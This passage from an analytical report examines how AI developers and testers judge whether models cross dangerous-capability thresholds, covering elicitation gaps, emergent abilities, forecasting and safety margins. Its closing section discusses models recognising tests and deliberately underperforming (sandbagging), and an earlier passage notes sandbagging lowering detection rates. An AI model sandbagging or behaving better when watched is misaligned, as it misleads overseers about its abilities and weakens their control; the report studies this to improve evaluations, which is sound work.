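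A method based on features such as the length and style of the answers did not perform significantly better than the baseline overall, so the useful information was not simply in those features. In cybersecurity, hiding the model's tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, and hiding its written reasoning raised it to 0.75. In coding, hiding tool use made no difference. The effect of hiding reasoning matters to outside testers because companies often withhold it. The researchers' method still beat the baseline on coding transcripts without reasoning from all six closed models they tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

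The method failed badly in early 2025, when companies introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simplest item response scale, that is like expecting a model to pass half of its tasks when it would pass about 90% to 95%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only cut the error roughly in half.

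Pairwise judging went wrong when the relationship between a model's way of working and its ability changed. A greater distance between the new models and the old ones does not seem to have been the cause, because in the later experiments the method was about as accurate for models well beyond the strongest reference model as for those close to it. A tester usually can't tell in advance that the relationship has changed, and the resulting error is unsafe because it makes a new kind of model look weaker than it is. Pairwise judging could give an early indication that a model with full marks is well ahead of its predecessors, but it would be risky to rely on a result showing that a model is not well ahead.

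### Successes on tests and success at work

Better transcripts or longer tasks would help measure a model's ability, but a model may do well on tests and much worse on the work that a threshold concerns. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

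Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do. He says benchmarks favour clear-cut problems over messy real work because a computer has to be able to grade the tasks. The gap between benchmark results and real work does look large. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, would pass about three quarters of three-hour tasks if its slope were 0.86.

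However, part of the gap may come from how people measure time. METR times skilled people who are new to a task and warns that someone already familiar with the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task it puts at three hours could be much longer by METR's measure. Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat an hour in OpenAI's estimates as equal to an hour in METR's, but they don't establish how much less able the models are at real work.

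In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of these, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. So models that had succeeded at nearly all the tasks in the old suite failed every time at a task that matters for automating AI research. That result doesn't show how far the designs were from being useful.

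### "Cannot rule out" as a verdict

When a model has passed the available tests, its developer often can't show whether it is above or below a threshold. Many developers now say that they "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. This describes the limits of the evidence, and it would be true whether the developer thought the chance that the model was past the threshold was 90%, or thought it was 5% but had no test that could exclude it.

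Developers have a good reason to add safeguards without waiting for a clearer answer. Suppose that safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to 1 unit of harm, and would prevent the 100 units that a model past the threshold would otherwise do. They are then worth adding if the probability that the model is past the threshold is above 1%, or above 2% if they would prevent only half the harm. The tester in the earlier example, who put this probability at 25% after the model got full marks, should add them in either case. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which it said might have dangerous biological capabilities.

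One drawback of a "cannot rule out" verdict is that it depends on the quality of the tests as well as the ability of the model. If two companies have equally able models, the one with worse tests will reach this verdict sooner. The verdict also lets a company put off saying that its model has crossed the threshold, which may matter if crossing it brings further duties.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. By the time it launched the model on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI first released Astra to a small group of organisations and widened access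 over the following days, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, reported in September that OpenAI would restrict requests that could lead to sophisticated attacks.

ASCII.jp also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability. That score alone could not have justified the Critical designation, because OpenAI's definition concerns attacks on hardened real systems, and a model could solve every problem in a benchmark without being able to carry out those attacks. The score does remove one reason to think the model was below the Critical level. In August that was enough to justify precautions, but a claim that Astra had met the definition needed evidence closer to the attacks the definition describes.

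Google's verdict on Gemini 4 Argon is more guarded. In July 2026 Helen King of Google DeepMind told Axios, for *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), that none of the company's models had reached a critical capability level, and that it would not launch one reaching such a level without appropriate mitigations. In Argon's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google concludes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". These include the first critical levels for help with cyberattacks and for biological information, and a level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight. This last level is a tracked capability level, a category Google added in April 2026, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

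Google could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" several thresholds. This is a weaker statement than OpenAI's in August, which was that it could not rule out that Astra had reached one. Google did not define how close counts as "approaching", so it is hard to say what evidence would have let it rule this out. Even so, Google added mitigations in response.

### Whether companies explain their verdicts

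In 2025 the main companies more often cited test results as evidence that a model was safe. An outside critic who reviewed that year's reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that they mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. The scores were often high, and the companies seldom said what score would have changed their minds.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said o3 was close to saturating one of them, and the model matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why such results put o3 below that threshold. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro below its own threshold because the model did not "consistently or completely"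 enable progress through the key stages. The scores Google DeepMind published came from six multiple-choice tests, without a human comparison. On hacking, OpenAI said its models could not succeed sufficiently at professional-level challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them.

The objection doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. Written tests leave out laboratory skill, and novices with AI later did poorly in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. But a company that relies on the gap between written tests and laboratory skill should say so, and say what result would show that the gap has closed. Otherwise it can call any score safe after seeing it.

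Later reports partly answer the criticism. For the lower thresholds, companies that reach a "cannot rule out" verdict no longer have to argue that a strong score is reassuring, which was the weakest step. Some reports also explain more of the reasoning that connects threats to tests. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it identified harmful scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and admits that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce.

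The safety report for Argon is 217 pages long, but Mowshowitz complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He sees all three companies moving towards holistic assessments, in which staff run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He finds their practical decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none will commit to anything in advance. The criticism applies almost unchanged to the higher thresholds, which companies still conclude their models do not reach. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 are an example.

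Outside testing doesn't necessarily fill this gap. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR, which had ten working days of access and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. But METR stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to what the critic asked for. In it, METR reaches a verdict on a threshold, gives the scores, explains why it doesn't trust them, and names the other evidence behind the verdict. A reader who doubts that the trend is a safe guide can at least see that the conclusion depends on it.

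## Whether results show how soon a threshold will be crossed

METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on the trend across earlier models. Testers can also use a trend to estimate when a later model will cross a threshold, but they need to know how far current models are from the threshold and how fast models are improving. A single test result shows at most the distance. Testers have to compare several models to measure the rate of improvement, and they can't measure it if every model has failed every attempt.

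### How steady gains can look like a jump

Suppose a hacking task has ten steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task 0.6¹⁰ of the time, or 0.6%. Now suppose that each year's model is ten percentage points more reliable per step than the last, and that testers give each model 20 attempts:

| Year | Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Chance that all 20 attempts fail |
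|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% | 0.02% |

The models improve by the same amount per step every year, but the testers would probably see no successes in the first three years, then about two in the fourth and seven in the fifth. Someone who counted only completed tasks might conclude after the third year that the models were not improving.

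The low score in year 2 doesn't guarantee a later rise, though. A model that nearly always fails at one step, like the model that couldn't find the vulnerable machine in the practice network, could have the same score. Its success rate could then stay at 0.6% for years unless later training taught it that step.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps in test scores are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In one example, versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic below 13 billion parameters, and at that size scores rose abruptly. If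 dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, one could appear without warning.

People can misread a series of failures. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than guessing, with about eight times as much training computation and no such redesign.

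In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Their explanation works like the ten-step example. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* digits right with probability about *p*ᴸ, so a steady rise in *p* can look like a sudden rise in the share of perfect answers. They checked this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. That figure is hard to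 interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those scores.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six tests, they found that models gave more probability to the right answers well before their scores rose. But they also saw jumps on tests where the model only had to choose between a few answers, and they could not use the smoother measure to predict when a jump would come.

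A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter for safety, because an exploit with only nine of its ten steps right fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about in practice may itself be all-or-nothing. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right, testers have a chance of early warning, provided they can find a finer measure before the jump happens.

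### What later work found

Results can sometimes show how soon a threshold will be crossed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on reasoning problems with several steps. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation and then rose suddenly. The researchers fitted a trend to all but the best five models, and it accurately predicted how those five would do on every intermediate step. It failed only for the final step, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The researchers suggest that errors built up over the earlier steps.

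In other cases a finer measure still shows a jump. Snell and colleagues found jumps on two standard benchmarks even when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear once a model predicts text well enough, and that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

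Scores on multiple-choice tests, which developers often use to measure biological knowledge, are hard to predict for another reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 5% to 25%, it will now choose the wrong one. On a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with training computation for about 90% of questions, but its probability relative to the other options did so for about 40%.

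Chance in training can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, randomly reset its final layers 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 learned the format. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not create the split.

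If frontier models behave in the same way, one model's failure is only weak evidence that its successor will fail too. Suppose one training run in five at a given size produces a certain ability. A developer whose model lacks it would have a 20% chance of getting it each time they trained another model of that size. But Zhao and colleagues worked with small models, and the ability in the MMLU experiment was mostly a matter of answering in the right format, so their result is only a reason to be careful about large ones.

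It is also unclear how often trends are smooth. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as models got better at predicting text. The other 28 included emergent abilities, but also tasks on which better models did worse and tasks with no trend or too much noise to see one. The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. For one set of common-sense questions, it was smooth in one research group's results but went up and down in another's. Anyone extrapolating a score towards a danger threshold therefore has to check that the trend holds for that particular test.

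Snell and colleagues developed a way to forecast a jump in ability while every available model is still guessing. Finetuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear earlier. They finetuned weak models on different numbers of examples, recorded where the jump occurred each time, and extrapolated back to models that had seen only the few examples in a prompt. In some cases, this predicted the jump using models trained with a quarter of the computation at which it occurred. For a developer that quadruples its computation every year, that would be a year's warning. However, they tested the method on tasks that larger models could already do. The method also needs worked examples, which would be dangerous to produce for weapons tasks.

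According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The most defensible conclusion is that some but not all jumps can be predicted from finer measurements, and that testers often can't tell in advance which ones.

### Whether simpler abilities give warning

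Many developers' safety plans rely on finding simpler abilities, or precursors, before dangerous ones appear. The argument has three premises:

1. A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the precursor.
2. Testers will detect the precursor when it appears.
3. Enough time will pass between the two for the developer to act.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers can't currently justify these premises rigorously. On the first, they accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door, but say nobody has a good method for showing that one ability must come before another. The second premise depends on drawing out what the model can do. On the third, nobody can predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. Both abilities might come from the same underlying improvement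 and arrive together. Developers could learn how far to trust their forecasts from a track record, but there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

The third premise seems the weakest. The first is fairly safe when the precursor is a step in the task itself and no other route avoids that step. AISI's simulated attack on a company network shows both points. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, got halfway through on average, and this was a real warning. By April, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete the attack. A developer who had planned to start work on safeguards when a model got halfway would have had about two months.

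A precursor can also appear without the dangerous ability following. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small models in which he had deliberately blocked an ability from developing. In one set of ten runs, the precursor appeared every time, always as a false alarm. A stricter signal that combined several conditions gave none. Howe checked his claims about false alarms on 33 blocked runs, and by the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 33 runs would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%. His preprint covers only small models and abilities whose workings researchers already understand, so it can't show that dangerous abilities in large models have equally reliable precursors.

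### How tests fall behind ability

Even when a precursor gives warning, testers need tests that reach dangerous levels of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han model this problem in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with tests spread along it. Testers estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level at which any test detects danger. The estimate can't be too high, because their model leaves out false alarms, but it will be too low whenever the most demanding tests miss danger that is present.

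If the tests detect danger at a rate of *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that they have missed a threshold the system has passed by *d* units is

P(missed) = e^(−*kd*)

A system one unit past the threshold goes undetected 14% of the time when *k* = 2 and 61% of the time when *k* = 0.5. The estimate settles at about 1/*k* units below the true level. Testers could correct for this by adding 1/*k* back, but in practice they don't know *k*.

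Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and assume danger rises by one unit per period. They compare strong testing with testing that has a quarter of the detection rate, then repeat the comparison with a detection rate that collapses above level 6, as it might if nobody had funded harder tests.

| Testing | Average delay when testers notice the crossing | Chance that they never notice it |
|---|---|---|
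| Strong at every level | 0.5 periods | Close to zero |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 1.27 periods | About 40% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second row only because it leaves out crossings that testers never notice. Setting the threshold above the point where testing drops off raises the chance that testers will miss the crossing to more than 80%.

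The paper names competition as a main cause of such gaps. Companies racing to release models may stop paying for new tests, and the harm goes unnoticed for a while because the older tests remain accurate until models become too capable for them. Competition can also mean fewer and larger jumps between models, giving testers fewer chances to see how danger rises with ability. Systems that deliberately underperform would lower the detection rate further, and staff facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms.

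Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between levels just above current models and the threshold itself. Testers who concentrate on the levels just above current models fall further behind if danger rises faster than they expect, while those who test only at the threshold see no trend on the way there. The advice seems sound, but the figures in the table are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from the real evaluations they looked at, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

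### Forecasting a behaviour before it appears

A test with no successes may still contain information about how close a model came to succeeding. Jones and colleagues use this information in their forecasts of rare behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning those most likely to produce the behaviour. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to follow a pattern:

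−log(highest probability among *n* queries) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*a*)

Here *C* and *a* are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 2,400.

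Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a broader set of comparisons, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they report that 72% were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous direction, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

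The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, which an attacker who adapts to the model's replies won't do. It also extrapolates over the number of queries to one model, so it doesn't predict how the next model will behave. A developer who knows how many queries arrive each day could still use it to estimate how long that model can stay in use before the behaviour becomes likely. Applying the method to successive models might show their highest probabilities rising before the first success, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

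### Near-zero scores and what happened next

A benchmark score can rise from near zero to a high level within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a frontier model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. The foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave a score of 30.16% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software the foundation uses to compare models like for like.

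QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, had since corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a new set. But errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best score at launch would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

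The March score of 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence that models could not then do the tasks under the conditions of the test, but it gave no indication of how fast they were improving. That rate can be estimated with hindsight. If the scores are treated as success rates on the simplest item response scale, the best model's ability rose by about 4.5 units in the four months to July and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. By this measure there was no jump, although the score went from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in half a year. The March score was consistent with that rate, which implied a score of 50% in about five months, but also with a quarter of a unit a month, which implied 21 months.

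These benchmarks attract attention because scores on them rose quickly, so they aren't a representative sample for estimating how often a rapid rise follows a near-zero score. Still, they show that a near-zero score is not enough reason to assume that a threshold is more than a year away.

### How far to trust a trend

Once models succeed at some tasks in a test and fail at others, forecasters can measure a rate of improvement, but the rate depends on the period they choose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time for its 50% time horizon of 196 days over all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a similar measurement for hacking tasks. AISI first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later revised it to 4.7 months, but newer models then exceeded both trends. The table shows how long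 each trend would take to reach a threshold of 16 times the current horizon, or four doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time to a 16-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 2.1 years |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 1.0 years |
| AISI, first estimate | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| AISI, revised estimate | 4.7 months | 1.6 years |

The shorter periods reflect recent progress better but contain fewer models, so a few unusual ones can change the result. The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. Smaller errors matter much less. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and cut recent horizons by up to 20%, but models would make up that difference in a month at the same rate.

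Some trends have held well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 166 by September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the actual figure as 167. A forecast made the same way before April 2024 would have done badly, because growth after that date was about 90% faster. At the old rate of roughly 8 points a year, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to only about 159 by September 2026.

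The index rose steadily over the same months in which scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6%. A broad average changes smoothly because scores on different tests rise steeply at different times. A danger threshold usually concerns one kind of ability, such as carrying out a complete attack on a hardened system, so progress toward it is more like progress on a single test than like the change in the average. To predict from the index when models will cross such a threshold, a forecaster would also need outside evidence of the index score at which models can carry out such an attack.

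## Whether the test drew out what the system can do

Single results and trends both depend on the tools, instructions and computing budget that testers give a system, as well as on the system itself. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did on a test and what it can do with better prompts, better tools, more computing power or further training. If the gap is wide, repeated failures may reflect the testers' methods rather than the system's limits.

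Barnett and Thiergart give an example from hacking. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common programming flaw that lets an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

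A gap this large can greatly change how much testers can learn from a run of failures. Suppose a system near a danger threshold would do as well as GPT-4 Turbo did with each set-up. With the original set-up, 20 failures in a row would be only weak evidence that a system was far from the threshold, as in the earlier example with a 5% success rate. With the better scaffolding, a system near the threshold would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 20 independent attempts. Testers who had only the original set-up could not have known that their evidence was so weak.

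### From failing a test to lacking an ability

Testers who conclude from uniform failure that a system lacks a dangerous ability rely on four premises:

1. A system with the ability could pass the tasks.
2. The testers drew out at least as much ability as anyone who might misuse the system could.
3. The system did not deliberately underperform.
4. Better methods will not change the result while people are relying on it.

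If all four premises are true, a system near the threshold would almost certainly succeed at least once in a long test, but it might fail every time if any of them is false. Doubts about the premises therefore limit how strong the evidence can be, however many attempts the testers make.

To see how low the limit can be, suppose that the premises are independent and equally likely to be true, and that a system near the threshold would fail every attempt if any of them were false.

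| Chance that each premise is true | Chance that all four are true | Most that failures can favour "far" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 95% | 81% | 5.4 to 1 |
| 99% | 96% | 25 to 1 |

With 90% confidence in each premise, someone who started with even odds can't get the probability that the system is near the threshold below about 26%, even after a million failures. Raising confidence in one premise to 99% doesn't help much either, since it only moves the limit from 2.9 to 1 against the system being near the threshold to 3.6 to 1 against.

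Testers can support the first premise with a positive control, but whether it holds also depends on what they count as the system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testers usually assess one model at a time, whereas an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out. The pair might pass a test that neither model passes alone.

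### How hard the testers should try

In 2024 METR published guidelines meant to let outsiders check the second premise. It asked testers to train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, then improve its performance on practice tasks before giving it the real test. Testers were then to read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples include refusals and bugs that cut off the end of the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one task might cause problems on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of its token budget, but telling it to hurry may lead to more mistakes.

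Testers following the guidelines fix spurious failures, such as refusals and bugs, wherever they find them, or count those runs as successes. They try in good faith to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but don't correct any that still occur in the final test. Separating the two kinds of failure can weaken a negative result. If a model fails all 50 attempts and 30 of the failures turn out to be refusals or bugs, only 20 attempts tested its ability, and the 95% upper bound on its success rate rises from 5.8% to 13.9%.

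METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method. Its categories are still useful for judging newer results, although it isn't always clear which category a failure belongs in. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, including ignoring corrections, skipping cheap checks and not following instructions. The 2024 guidelines would probably class some of these as spurious, since they list submitting an unchecked answer with budget to spare as an easily fixed fault. That looks less convincing two years later, because Anthropic's own researchers use these models and the company would presumably have fixed such mistakes if the fix were easy.

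Mowshowitz disputes a similar judgement in *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on that model's system card. Some of the model's experiments had failed, in one case after it sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. He replies that no smart user would let that happen, that better instructions would help, and that what matters is what such a user can get from the model. This is a good objection if the threshold concerns how much a model speeds up researchers, because they would step in, but it is weaker if the threshold concerns a model that does research by itself, because needing someone to check on it is then a real limitation.

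According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers base their effort on how much the attackers they are worried about would invest in drawing out a model's abilities, and on which techniques those attackers could use. Some attackers could remove a model's safety restrictions, while others would rely on common tools and known tricks for getting around refusals. Developers therefore keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing, sometimes with extra training in the ability of concern. If a new model is only slightly better than the last, developers may be able to use their experience with the earlier one to estimate what more effort would add, but they need new experiments after a big jump in ability.

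### Measuring the gap

Testers can measure part of the gap between a system's score and what it can do by changing only one condition, and computing budget is the easiest to vary. In the AISI study of token budgets, newer models gained the most from a larger budget, so a gap measured on last year's model will tend to be too small for this year's. Where extra tokens stop helping, as on that study's medical tasks, better tools or further training might still raise the score. Scaffolding can matter as much as budget, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation compares models with a standard harness.

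These comparisons measure how much a particular change adds, but they can't show how much ability is left to find. Testers need a model whose full ability they already know to measure that. METR suggested using a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. One team locks the model, and a second team tries to draw out the ability without the password.

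A recovery rate measures the second team's success. Suppose the model passes 60% of tasks with the password and 5% without it, and the second team gets it to pass 49%. The team has recovered 44 of the 55 missing percentage points, or 80%. If the team routinely did this well, it could argue that its results on ordinary models were not far below the models' full ability. The argument would be weaker for a model that hid an ability without being trained to, because that ability might be harder to recover than one a research team had locked on purpose.

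### Safety margins

Testers can't expect to close the gap completely, so they can require a safety margin between a measured result and the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques, treating results as valid only for a limited time, or both. Techniques often improve quickly after a model's release, so abilities that nobody could draw out at launch may be accessible a few months later.

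The margin should be large enough to cover everything that could separate the measured result from what someone could eventually do with the system. If systems and threshold have places on one scale of ability, the system is safely below the threshold when

measured ability + elicitation gap + later gains from better methods + measurement error < threshold

Suppose a system scores 2 and the threshold is 5, which leaves a margin of 3 units. When other teams retested earlier models, the largest improvement they found was 1.5 units. Better methods have been adding 0.2 units a month to existing models' scores, and the measurement error is 0.6. A claim that the system will stay below the threshold for six months needs a margin of 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 3.3 units, so the test result doesn't support it. The result does support the same claim for three months, which needs only 2.7 units.

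The elicitation gap is the hardest of these terms to justify. On the simplest item response scale, GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5% to 71% is 3.8 units, so a margin of 1.5 units would have been much too small. Testers who set the margin at the largest gap ever seen could seldom clear any model, but a margin based on a typical gap would sometimes be far too small, most likely when someone had just invented a much better elicitation method.

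In its 2024 guidelines, METR asked testers to declare that their margin was sufficient and that they knew of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, someone would later check both declarations by having another team try to beat the result and by comparing the projected ability with what people eventually achieved. A record of such checks would be the best basis for setting a margin, but it would have to be long. Even if 20 retests in a row stayed within the margin, the chance of the next one exceeding it could still be as high as about one in seven, by the rule of three. Developers also have to set margins for new models before such a record exists. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its early sixfold safety buffer, which it could not confidently justify.

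### Systems that recognise a test

The third premise is that the system did not deliberately underperform. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this were imperfect. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also said a model could temporarily reduce its performance on tests of dangerous capabilities. It might do this because a person had told it to, or for a reason of its own, such as improving its chances of being deployed.

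A system may recognise a test and still do its best, as most people do in an exam, rather than sandbag. In a capability test, recognition matters only if it changes how hard the system tries. It is a more direct problem for alignment assessments, which look at whether a model behaves well, because a model that recognises the assessment may behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic's report argues that its alignment assessments are only partly undermined when a model recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz objects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that this could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. His point about misaligned models also applies to capability tests. How strongly a failed test suggests that a system is harmless depends on how often a dangerous system would fail it, so knowing that systems in general rarely fail on purpose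 doesn't offer much reassurance. Suppose that 1% of all systems would fail a test on purpose, but 50% of capable and misaligned systems would. A failure could then favour "harmless" over "capable and misaligned" by a likelihood ratio of at most 2 to 1.

One check is to search the test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The sample included transcripts from the finished model and two partly trained versions. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic doesn't assume that a model would always mention its sandbagging in its visible reasoning, but thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it.

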